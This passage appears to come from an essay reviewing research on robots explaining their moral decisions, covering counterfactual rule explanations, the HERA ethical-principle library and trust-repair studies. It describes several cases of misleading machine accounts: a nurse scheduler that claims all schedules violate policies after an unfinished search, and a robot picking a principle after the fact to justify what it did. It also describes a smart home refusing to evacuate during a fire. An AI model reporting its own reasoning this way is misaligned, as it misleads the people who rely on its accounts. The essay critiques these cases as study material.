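The alternative has to be the one the listener has in mind, though. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive answer explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Readers preferred the full answer, and Winikoff suspects that few of them had been expecting a toss.

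### From formulas to English

The program produces the robot's sentences by rewriting formulas. For the rule against stealing, it first replaces the costly variable with "for every item", then turns "always not" into "not ever". It then arranges the remaining statements into a clause. If one of them is an action, it becomes the main verb. Other statements about the robot come after "while", and statements about the item go into a "which" clause. The result is that the robot must not "leave the store while holding any thing which I have not bought". Templates turn such clauses into replies, with "must" for rules and "would have" for counterfactuals.

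The first of these steps changes the meaning of the other rule. When asked for its rules, the robot says it must leave the store "while holding everything", but the rule it follows is to leave with as many items as possible. If leaving without everything counted as complete failure, leaving with the glasses would be no better than leaving with nothing, and the robot would have no reason to buy them. Kasenberg and colleagues knew they were simplifying. They considered a wording like "as little as possible" but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex. They may be right for a shop with two items, but a user who took the robot's statement literally would misunderstand how it makes decisions.

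### The leash in the same notation

Neither of Kasenberg's papers mentions a dog, so the rules and numbers that follow are an invented illustration. Suppose the dog-walking robot has two rules:

⟨p⟩. G ¬abandoned(p)

⟨d⟩. F (goHome ∧ holding(d))

The statement abandoned(p) becomes true if the robot leaves person p in danger, and holding(d) is true while it has dog d on the leash. The first rule, never to leave a person in danger, has priority 1. The second, to come home with the dog, has priority 0. Three trajectories are possible:

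| Trajectory | Violations of the person rule | Violations of the dog rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on to the leash | 1 | 0 |
| Rescue the woman and go home | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue the woman, find the dog and go home | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the second option. When its owner asks why it let go of the leash, the program adds an overriding rule never to let go. The only trajectory that obeys this rule is to hold on, which violates the higher-priority person rule. The robot answers that it could have kept hold of the leash, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the owner asks which rules, it tells her about the woman.

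Then she asks why it didn't come home with the dog. The overriding rule is now to come home with the dog, and two trajectories obey it. The planner picks the better one, in which the robot rescues the woman and then finds the dog. That trajectory breaks no rules, whereas the robot broke one by going straight home, so the counterfactual is better than what the robot did.

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has already followed the best possible plan, so their program has no template for an alternative that turns out to be better. It has one for a worse alternative and one for an equally good alternative. With the second, the robot would say that it could have gone home with the dog and that this would not have broken more important rules. That is literally true, but it makes the two options sound equally good, like the glasses and the watch. The owner expects to hear something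 like "I should have looked for the dog."

A programmer could add that sentence in an afternoon, since the two costs it depends on are already available to compare. It is harder to see when the robot would need it. A planner that can find the third trajectory when the owner asks should have found it at the crossing. Perhaps it had too little time there and has more at home, in which case the robot really would discover its mistake while answering.

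It seems more likely, though, that the designers never gave the robot an action for searching. The third row is then missing from the table both when the robot acts and when it explains, so the robot goes straight home and never mentions that it could have searched. When the owner asks why it didn't bring the dog home, it compares what it did with holding on and replies that holding on would have broken more important rules. Every step of the calculation is correct, but the owner comes away believing that the robot had to choose between her dog and the woman's life.

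### What 89 readers thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the shopping robot's answers on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 89 participants with usable data read five short dialogues between a human and the robot. The dialogues came in three versions. The first used the program's real output. The second used vague replies that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible." The third had the same content as the real output but barely translated the formulas, so the robot cited rules such as "eventually leave the store and holding the watch".

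After each dialogue, participants rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate (intelligibility), that they understood how it makes decisions (their mental model of the robot), and that they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

| Measure | Overall effect of the version | Real output against vague replies | Real output against barely translated formulas |
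|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | Higher, p < .001 | Higher, p < .001 |
| Mental model | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | Higher, p = .001 | Higher, p < .001 |
| Trust | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | Not significant, p = .060 | Higher, p = .004 |

Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that their study confirmed their hypothesis that people would trust the robot more when it explained itself in English than in either of the other versions. The results confirm only that participants trusted it more than when it recited formulas, which is unsurprising. The comparison with the vague replies is more interesting because it tests whether people trust a robot more when it tells them which rules it followed and what it would otherwise have done. That difference missed the usual .05 threshold for significance. With 89 people spread over three versions, the study may have been too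 small to detect a real effect reliably, but it can't be cited as showing one.

The 2020 paper correctly reports the trust result as an advantage over one version. Kasenberg and colleagues add that the study shouldn't count as support for the explanation algorithm itself, because the versions differed mainly in how they put explanations into English.

The participants also rated only their own understanding. Nobody tested it by asking them, for instance, to predict what the robot would do in a shop with three items. And every version gave some explanation, so the study couldn't test whether explaining is better than saying nothing. Winikoff's study did include a group that got no explanations. Among 104 participants, those who read contrastive explanations trusted a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone more than those who read full explanations. But neither kind produced significantly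 more trust than no explanation. In two of six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

### Faithful by construction

The case that the robot's answers are faithful rests on how the program works, since trust ratings couldn't show this. As Arnold and colleagues explain, the planner only looks for the trajectory that violates the robot's rules least. So if φ is true of what the robot did, any trajectory that made φ false would have been at least as bad by those rules, and the robot reports this. The same rules, priorities and planner produce both the action and the answer, so there is no separate explainer of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

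The program constructs the counterfactual trajectory after the user asks, and the robot may never have considered that exact sequence of actions in the shop. The answer is still faithful because the planner would have ranked the sequence the same way at the time. Arnold and colleagues describe the answers as accurate but imprecise, and rely on follow-up questions to fill in the detail.

Other researchers still see this guarantee as a reason to compute explanations instead of having a language model write them. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) covers robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of checks and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly. One earlier system gives the tree and its current state to a language model to answer questions. Love and colleagues object that these answers are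 not guaranteed to match the tree's logic. They also report that people in a follow-up study found them less understandable and less trustworthy than answers from templates.

The guarantee covers how the robot derives its answer from its rules and its model of the world, but not the rules or the model themselves.

### Mistaken perception and bad luck

The program assumes that the robot observes the world completely and correctly. Suppose the dog-walking robot again mistakes a cardboard figure for a woman in danger. Its planner counts the figure as a person, and the robot truthfully says that holding on to the leash would have broken a more important rule. Follow-up questions would reveal that it believed there was a woman. But it could not consider what it would have done without that belief, because its counterfactuals change only its actions, not its starting picture of the world.

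Love and colleagues' program instead explains an action by stating what would have had to be different for the robot to act otherwise. In their example, a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer instead of repeating the sequence. It explains that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. A caregiver who thought the user was perfectly cheerful would know at once to check the frustration reading. Similarly, if the dog-walking robot said, "If I hadn't detected a person in the road, I would have kept hold of the leash," its owner would know to check the camera image. The owner would want both kinds of explanation, because the shopping robot's kind is better for learning what the robot values, and Love and colleagues' kind is better for finding out what it got wrong.

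The explanation program also works only in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that, where possible, it attributes whatever the user asks about to the robot's own behaviour. Suppose that when the gripper overheated and opened just before a woman stumbled, the robot's log recorded this as the action of letting go of the leash. The program would compare trajectories and report that keeping hold would have broken more important rules. That would be plausible but false, the kind of account the program was designed to avoid. To prevent this, the robot would have to record the commands it sent to the gripper separately from what the gripper did.

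The planner can handle probabilities by comparing the violations it expects on average. But under strict priorities, no amount of obedience to the dog rule can make up for any violation of the person rule. Even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving someone in danger then outweighs the certain loss of the dog, so the robot would let go of the leash for every van. The numerical weighing that Baum and colleagues propose avoids this problem, but then enough lost dogs would outweigh a person. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a decision that was sensible but turned out badly, and say that finding out will take experiments with people.

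### Rules that resist translation

The program can translate only simple formulas into English. Each must have a single "always" or "eventually" at the front, followed by statements joined by "and". Kasenberg and colleagues think allowing "or" would be fairly easy, but combining several temporal operators would be much harder. They aren't convinced that every formula in their language has a coherent English equivalent.

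The leash case runs into this limit because the robot ought to have a rule that whenever it lets go of a dog, it eventually finds the dog again. This rule needs an "eventually" inside an "always", so the program can't put it into English. The planner can't use it either, because it accepts only rules whose violation or fulfilment becomes certain after a finite number of steps. While the robot is out in the street, it may still find the dog, and after finding it, it may let go again, so it never becomes certain that the robot has broken or obeyed the rule.

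A programmer could get round this by copying the form of the rule against stealing:

⟨d⟩. G ¬(goHome ∧ letGo(d) ∧ ¬lookedFor(d))

The planner can use this version, which the program would translate roughly as "I must not go home while having let go of any dog which I have not looked for." The sentence is awkward but clear. The rule is slightly different, though, because the robot could satisfy it by glancing round the corner.

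Translating English into logic is also difficult. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) presents a method for translating plain instructions into temporal logic with a statistical guarantee of correctness. The method might work well for "bring the dog home by six", but it wouldn't help much with "take good care of her", because the owner may not know what that requires until something goes wrong. Someone has to decide on a more definite rule, and the robot will then justify its actions by citing that person's decision instead of what the owner said.

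### When the planner runs out of time

The method is also slow, because the time its algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other things. On a conference poster about the same work, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call it "impractical for nontrivial domains". An owner can wait a minute for an explanation, but the robot at the crossing has about a second to choose. If it has to settle for a rough plan, it can no longer be assumed to have acted optimally.

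Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler, which works much like the shopping robot, can base an explanation on an unfinished search. When a user questions part of the schedule, the program forbids that part, runs the planner again and reports which policies the new schedule would violate. Asked why a nurse called Zelda was off on a particular Saturday, it finds that any other arrangement would go against her wish to have Saturdays off. Asked why another nurse, Howard, didn't have the day shift on a certain Thursday, it has to search through everyone's preferences. After five seconds without a new result, it stops and uses the last schedule it found, in which a nurse called Yanni has to work nights instead of days.

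The program then tells the user that with Howard on the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies". It hasn't established this, because it stopped before finishing its search. It adds a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but the note doesn't withdraw the claim that they would all violate something. The claim may well be true, but the template was written for searches that finish, and nobody adjusted it for those that don't. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information than the Howard answer gave, compared with three for the Zelda answer. One of them wanted all the reasons for the decision instead of the note.

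### Who ranks the rules

Even a perfect planner with perfect sensors can only justify its actions by the rules it has. If the rental company had given the dog rule the higher priority, the robot would have held on to the leash and let the van hit the woman. It would still have answered that it could have helped her, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. This would accurately explain what the robot did, but it would be an appalling justification. The fault would at least be easy to see, because the owner could ask the robot for its rules and hear which it had put first, which she couldn't do with a trained network.

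She might also be able to correct it. In the version that Arnold and colleagues describe, a user can add a rule by saying "you must" and remove one by saying "you may". The user can also test a change before making it. If the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything," the robot replies that it would have left without breaking any rules, and the user can then say, "Make it so." The published dialogues don't show any check on who may change which rule, so a thief could presumably remove the rule against stealing from their own robot in the same way. These commands also wouldn't help the owner of a robot that had no action for searching, because they change its rules but not the actions it can perform.

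The robot also cannot justify the ranking itself. It can tell the user that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch, but it can't explain why, because the ranking comes from numbers a designer entered. To explain it, the robot would need a principle from which the ranking follows. Other researchers have built robots that justify their choices by naming an ethical theory.

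## A robot that explains its choice by naming an ethical principle

IMMANUEL is a talking robot head that discusses moral dilemmas. In one, a care robot could lie to a patient for the good of his health. IMMANUEL can answer that the principle of double effect forbids the lie, because "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means". The shopping robot could only cite its rules in the order its designers had ranked them. IMMANUEL's reason is more general and also applies to cases for which nobody wrote a rule.

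*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the robot and its software library, HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). HERA contains several ethical principles, each written as a logical formula. The software checks whether a formula is true for a given action and description of the situation. If it is, the action is permissible according to that principle.

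### The lie as a causal model

A robot has the job of getting Mr. Smith, an elderly man, to exercise and eat healthy food. He is very unmotivated, so the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This isn't true, but he believes it and starts exercising. To judge the lie, HERA needs what Lindner and colleagues call a causal agency model, which has six parts:

| Part of the model | In the lying dilemma |
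|---|---|
| Actions | lie; refrain |
| Consequences | false belief; motivated; exercises; healthy |
| Causal links | false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises |
| Intentions | by lying, the robot intends the lie itself and Mr. Smith's health |
| Values | false belief −1; healthy +5; unhealthy −5 |
| Options | exactly one of the two actions |

The sign := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The causal links never form a loop, so once the robot picks an option, the software can work out everything that follows.

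The software also needs a definition of "cause". It counts A as a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. To check, it switches A off, leaves the rest of the model alone and recalculates. If the robot lied but Mr. Smith didn't believe the lie, he would have no motivation, wouldn't exercise and would stay unhealthy. His false belief is therefore a cause of his good health, and under one of the principles this decides the case.

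### Three principles and the same lie

The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total value. Lying scores −1 for the false belief and +5 for good health, a total of 4. Refraining from lying scores −5. The principle therefore requires the robot to lie.

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another option "dominates" it, meaning that the other option has all of its good consequences, has no additional bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. Neither option dominates here, because lying gives Mr. Smith a false belief and not lying leaves him unhealthy, so the robot may do either.

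The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions that have both good and bad consequences. HERA permits such an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad.

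The lie fails only the condition about means, because the robot makes Mr. Smith healthy by way of his false belief. (If the designers put the −1 on the act of lying instead of on the belief, the lie fails at the first condition.)

IMMANUEL's sentence about a bad means reports this failure. The software records which conditions an action meets or violates, and the robot picks a matching sentence pattern from a database. With the same model and the same numbers, a utilitarian version would instead say something like "You are allowed to lie, because good health at the price of a false belief is better than poor health."

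Some of the verdicts are odd. In another dilemma, an overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. If they don't, all four drown. Double effect permits throwing him in because he would have drowned anyway, so the software doesn't count the throw as a cause of his death. A robot that explained this verdict in full would have to say that throwing the man into the sea didn't cause his death. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but consider them irrelevant to their purposes.

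### Extracting reasons from the formula

Early versions of HERA could not explain their judgements satisfactorily, according to Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019). They added a program that takes the formula behind a judgement and finds the facts that made the formula true or false.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the judgement. A necessary reason is a condition without which the judgement would have been different. The program gives priority to necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient one, because they tend to be short. For example, a runaway trolley is about to kill one person, and pulling a lever would send it towards another. A do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing any bad consequence, rules out pulling the lever. The program's reason is that pulling it causes the second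 person's death.

The preferred kind of reason doesn't always exist. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death alone is enough to make the action impermissible, so neither is necessary for that judgement, and the program has to fall back on the other kinds of reason. Explaining a judgement under double effect also takes the program several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for the two-person trolley case.

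### The lights that stopped an evacuation

A principle's verdicts can only be as sensible as the model it is applied to. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example using Juno, a system that re-implements HERA. They modelled a smart home in which a fire breaks out after dark. The home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. People being safe has a value of +10, and the lights being on has a value of −1 because they use electricity. The developers chose double effect as the home's principle and expected the home to switch on the lights and evacuate everyone.

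The robot refused to evacuate. People need the lights on to see their way out, so the lights being on was a bad consequence that served as a means to a good one.

Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected by a system to approve its values beforehand. The model looks straightforward, and many people would have missed the problem. The researchers behind Juno couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make the lights themselves harmless and the electricity use a side effect.

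But the same repair would let the care robot lie. A programmer could set the value of the false belief to zero and add "betrayed trust" as a further consequence of that belief, worth −1. The betrayal wouldn't help make Mr. Smith healthy, so the lie would meet all five conditions. The robot could then cite double effect to justify lying, as accurately as it now does to justify not lying.

### Asking why a plan lacks an action

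Robots usually carry out plans of several actions, and a user may want to ask about a step the robot left out. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues built a system that lets users ask why a plan contains an action, why it lacks one, or why one action comes before another (*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, 2022). Users also choose which ethical principle the explanation covers.

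The system turns the question into a constraint on the planner, much as the shopping robot's program does, but the new plan must also satisfy the chosen principle:

- For deontology, which in this system only forbids actions that are bad in themselves, the system removes those actions from the planner's options.
- For do-no-harm, it keeps track of the bad facts that the plan's own actions produce, and requires that none of them remain at the end.
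- For utilitarianism, it makes the planner aim for the best final state that any plan can reach.

If no plan satisfies both the question and the principle, the system drops the principle and plans again so that it still has a plan to compare. It then checks whether each plan is permissible, extracts the reasons and puts the difference into words. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) also describes answering contrastive questions by adding constraints to the planning model.

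Krarup and colleagues illustrate the system with the standard trolley problem, in which five people will die unless a railway conductor pulls a lever, which would kill one other person. The planner follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends not pulling it. The conductor asks why he shouldn't. No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies do-no-harm, so the system makes one without that restriction. Its explanation is that refraining is permissible because he doesn't cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because he would cause the one.

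The conductor asks the same question again but chooses utilitarianism. The system replies that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. He agrees and pulls the lever.

The second answer is misleading because the system judges each plan by a different principle, and both plans pass. The answer omits that do-no-harm forbids pulling, which the first answer included, and that utilitarianism forbids refraining, which Krarup and colleagues state. The conductor could easily conclude that both options are fine.

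### Predicting the robot's next judgement

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online to test the explanations and analysed responses from 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. (The group sizes they report add up to 242.) Each participant read the trolley problem and a robot's judgement of it based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six versions also covered the alternative action.

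Participants then read a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very fat man off a bridge into its path. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements, such as "both options are ethical". Participants thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing if they had read the utilitarian explanation than if they had read either of the others (p < .0001 in each comparison).

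This is decent evidence that people learned something from the explanations about how the robot reasons. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so participants couldn't have told them apart by their verdicts. But the deontological robot explained only that pulling a lever "is not inherently bad". In the model, whether pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad depends on a number that somebody enters. Participants had to guess that number, presumably from their own moral views, and they might guess less accurately if the robot's designers had unusual views.

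Mentioning the alternative made no significant difference, although two comparisons came close (p = .065 and p = .07). Every group received some explanation, and no participant asked the system a question, so the study tested the system's explanations but not the process of asking again under another principle.

### Choosing the principle after the event

That process raises the main difficulty with explaining an action by naming a principle. Here is how four of the principles would judge the leash case, in an invented model where a loose dog is worth −1, an injured woman −100 and an unhurt one +100:

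| Principle | Letting go | Holding on |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted, if the robot meant to save her | Doesn't apply |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden, because it causes the dog to be loose | Permitted, because HERA treats refraining as causing nothing |

Suppose again that the gripper overheated and opened by itself. When the owner asks why the dog is gone, the robot could search its principles for one that permits letting go, find utilitarianism, and tell her that letting go was permissible because a person's safety outweighs a lost dog. This is true and would justify letting go, but it doesn't explain why she lost her dog. If the robot had held on and the van had hit the woman, it could have cited do-no-harm instead. A robot with enough principles can justify almost anything it does, but a principle explains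 an action only if the robot used it to choose that action.

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), the robot IMMANUEL first expressed uncertainty about whether lying was right, then disagreed with the participant's view, whatever that was, and asked for a justification. This may be a good way to make people think, but it would be a bad way for a robot to account for its own behaviour, because its position would depend on who was asking.

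Even a principle that the robot consulted beforehand may not explain its choice. The Pareto principle permits both holding on and letting go, so the robot must have chosen between them on some other basis. Lindner and Möllney see a related problem in an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. Someone who visits a friend in hospital shouldn't say that he came because visiting isn't bad, since his friend would like to hear that he cares. Similarly, the dog's owner wants to know what made the robot let go, and the robot can't explain that by saying that letting go was not forbidden.

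Double effect is harder to misuse in this way because it depends on what the agent intended. A robot whose gripper opened by itself didn't let go in order to save anyone. But this only helps if the intentions in the model come from the robot's own records, and in HERA's examples the researchers write them in by hand. The verdict also depends on the model's causal links. If a programmer wrote that the robot was free to run because the dog was loose, rather than because the robot had let go of the leash, the loose dog would become a means to the rescue, and double effect would forbid letting go.

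### The designers' reply

Lindner and Möllney's program derives its reasons from the same formula that produced the judgement, so the explanation is faithful to the judgement, as with the shopping robot. That is enough for IMMANUEL because it is a head without arms and gives opinions about what others should do.

A robot that acts needs more, since its judgement might not affect what it does. The reply works for such a robot if the check runs before the action and can prevent it. Krarup and colleagues' planner meets this requirement in the conductor's first question, where do-no-harm both produced and explained the recommendation, but not in the second, where the conductor introduced a principle the planner hadn't used.

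Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel also defend giving a robot several principles. An action that satisfies many of them is likely to be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. Different principles can also give robots different personalities. These are good reasons to consult several principles before acting, but they don't support choosing one afterwards to explain the action.

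People may also blame a robot more if it seems unsure of its choice. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner (2018) showed 80 people a video of a robot that expressed either certainty or uncertainty about its decision in a dilemma. Participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more.

The choice of personality can also affect how much people blame a robot. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had IMMANUEL tell 30 students about other robots' decisions in four dilemmas, including the one about Mr. Smith. An experimenter controlled IMMANUEL from behind the participant. The students rated how much blame each robot deserved. Wächter and Lindner then worked out which decisions each ethical theory would recommend and added up the median ratings for those decisions.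 A utilitarian robot would receive 215 points of blame out of a possible 235, while a robot with a conventional set of rules would receive 60.

The students never met a robot that followed a theory, and the 60 depends on which rules the researchers chose. Still, most of the utilitarian robot's blame came from two everyday cases: letting a child watch a forbidden film, and donating money that a cashier had handed over by mistake. The students were almost evenly split on whether the robot should lie to Mr. Smith, with 16 in favor and 14 against.

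### Settling on principles before the robot acts

In some newer systems, people settle the principles in advance. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a robot to plan under several moral theories at once. Owners, regulators or the people affected approve the theories before the robot is deployed, and they can rank the theories or give some equal rank.

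In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away, and each hour of waiting carries a 60% risk of death, so his chance of surviving the wait is 16%. If he steals, the chance that both survive is 60%, that only Hal dies 15%, that only Carla dies 15%, and that both die 10%. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting both hours. Stealing is therefore preferable under a utilitarian theory but objectionable under one that includes a duty not to steal.

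For each action, the program builds an argument from the standpoint of each possible outcome. An outcome counts against an action if the outcome violates a theory, an alternative could have avoided the violation, and the action made the violation more likely. The program picks the action with the lowest probability of ending in such an outcome. This helps with a question the shopping robot's designers left open about sensible decisions that turn out badly. If a company takes a 50% chance of developing a life-saving drug instead of making a beauty product, and the research fails, the failure doesn't count against its decision. Kolker and colleagues use these arguments to choose actions, but a robot that stored them could also use them to explain what it did.

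*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) starts from broad principles such as beneficence and privacy. A language model drafts specific rules from them, and the user edits the rules and rates their importance from 1 to 5. The system then shows plans made with and without the rules side by side, so the user can see what the rules changed. It is a prototype with no reported user study, and users need to understand planning code. In an earlier evaluation, the language model succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time.

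When someone asks a robot built this way why it took an unauthorised shortcut, it should give the specific rule it followed and say who approved that rule. It shouldn't answer "beneficence", because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, that principle might justify the shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs a doctor but not for one on a leisure trip.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that training robots with rewards tends to build in a consequentialist ethics, one that judges actions only by their results, because it puts numbers on outcomes. If such a robot said it had acted out of duty, it would probably be naming a principle that played no part in its training. The paper proposes adding a unit that infers moral obligations from reasons, and further components that make the robot comply with those obligations,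 so that its reasons would constrain what it does.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) leaves the choice to users, who rank a robot's ethical dispositions in a profile. The dog's owner could decide before the walk how much her dog should count. But the designers decide which dispositions she can rank, and the paper warns that they may build in their own ethics without noticing. The robot deletes its data once the negotiation or the mission ends. This protects her privacy, but if the data include the ranking the robot applied, the ranking will be gone when she asks about the dog.

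## Experiments on how people respond to a robot's reasons

Scheutz and Malle expected justifications to reduce the blame that robots get for breaking norms. Malle later tested this with Phillips in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in total.

The experiments compare mere explanations with justifications that also give the norms and values behind the action. In the leash case, the owner would hear the same facts about the crossing either way, but the justification could add the clause "and a person's life matters more than keeping hold of a dog."

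Phillips and Malle found that justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness. They replicated the result and extended it to further cases. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues describe an earlier report by Phillips and Malle that found the same pattern in dilemmas where a robot may violate a norm whether it acts or not. In that report, correct explanations that left out the norms didn't have the same benefit.

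The effect held even when people thought the robot had done the wrong thing. On this evidence, an owner who thinks the robot should have kept hold of her dog would still find it more trustworthy if it told her which value it had put first. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame a robot for the particular violation while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

Similarly, football fans can think a referee got a penalty wrong and still respect him for citing the right rule. But the owner could also come to the opposite conclusion. She now knows that the robot ranks strangers above her dog and will presumably drop the leash again. If she disagrees with that ranking, she has a good reason to keep the robot at home, however competent it seems. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites research in which people deciding whether to delegate tasks to a robot considered its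 ability and intentions as well as their overall trust in it.

Not every experiment has found that a robot's reasons make much difference. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot did something morally ambiguous and explained it in one of five ways: as advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. Among people who watched the robot on video, which explanation it gave had no significant effect on moral judgments or trust. Perhaps a justification has to name the particular norm at stake, and calling an action "good" or "normal" is too vague to help.

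### When the robot risked the listener's safety

The dog's owner isn't a neutral observer, since she lost out when the robot saved the woman. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied people in a position more like hers. In a computer game, 44 students scouted for enemy troops behind a partner that could detect explosives. Half followed a four-legged robot and half a human soldier. On each of two missions, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no harm, but was meant to startle the students and damage their trust in their partner.

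Shortly afterwards, the partner gave its reasons. On one mission, it admitted it had failed to advise the student correctly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving." In both cases, it acknowledged it had exposed the student to danger.

The students rated their partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and its integrity (whether it was honest and principled) on five-point scales. These are the averages for both kinds of partner together:

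| Reason given | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner's benevolence rating returned to its starting level when it blamed its sensor, but fell further when it said it had chosen speed, although nothing else had gone wrong. The students had learned only that their partner knew about the risk and accepted it on their behalf. Kox and colleagues had expected the choice explanation to improve the partner's perceived ability more, since it didn't admit to a failure, but the averages slightly favored the sensor explanation. They found no difference between robot and human partners, though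 with 22 students in each group, they could have detected only a large one.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Phillips and Malle, even though a partner that gave its priorities did worse than one that reported a fault. The choice explanation hardly justified the decision, because it mentioned lost time without saying why time should outweigh the student's safety. A partner that said "other soldiers would have died if we had arrived late" might have done better. The error explanation also came close to an apology ("I failed to advise you correctly"), unlike the choice explanation, so contrition may explain part of the difference.

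The leash case falls between the two studies. The robot has a much better reason than saving time, but the person who hears it is the one who suffered from the robot's action. I expect the justification to improve the owner's opinion of the robot's principles more than it strengthens her belief that the robot cares about her dog.

### Apologies, denials and compensation

A company that has seen these ratings might prefer its robot to apologize or deny wrongdoing. Researchers who compare these strategies usually separate failures of competence, such as a slipping gripper, from failures of integrity, such as a broken promise.

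For people, the best way to regain trust may depend on whether the failure was one of integrity or ability. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes an earlier experiment about a tax accountant accused of deliberately filing taxes improperly. Participants trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed the allegation on office politics than after an apology. Unlike an apology for a slip, an apology for dishonesty confirms a flaw in the person's character. The evidence for robots is inconsistent. According to Kox and colleagues, some studies found that denials work better after failures of integrity and apologies after failures of ability, while another found the opposite.

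Denial may make people uncomfortable even where it preserves trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a lab study comparing apology, denial and compensation, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused the most discomfort after both kinds of failure. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* added explanation and silence to the comparison and found that compensation worked best. For the dog's owner, the obvious compensation would be for the robot to go back out and look for the dog. If the robot can't do that, it would make little sense to spend much effort on the wording of its apology.

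Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that results vary because people have different beliefs about robots' minds. An apology may work better on someone who thinks the robot can feel sorry. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that expressive cues seem to make people treat a robot's mistake as a social violation instead of a technical malfunction. If so, people might blame a dog-walking robot with a friendly face more than a plain machine for a slipping gripper.

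### What people want a robot to say when it refuses

A robot may have several true reasons for refusing an order and have to decide which to mention. Hanson and colleagues studied orders that were both wrong and hard to carry out. In their videos, a person tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The researchers told participants beforehand that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible.

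Each of the 97 American participants watched three of these orders. After each one, they saw four possible refusals and picked the one they preferred:

| What the robot says after "I cannot do that" | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| That it would be wrong | 132 |
| That it would be wrong, and how likely the robot is to fail | 126 |
| Nothing more | 20 |
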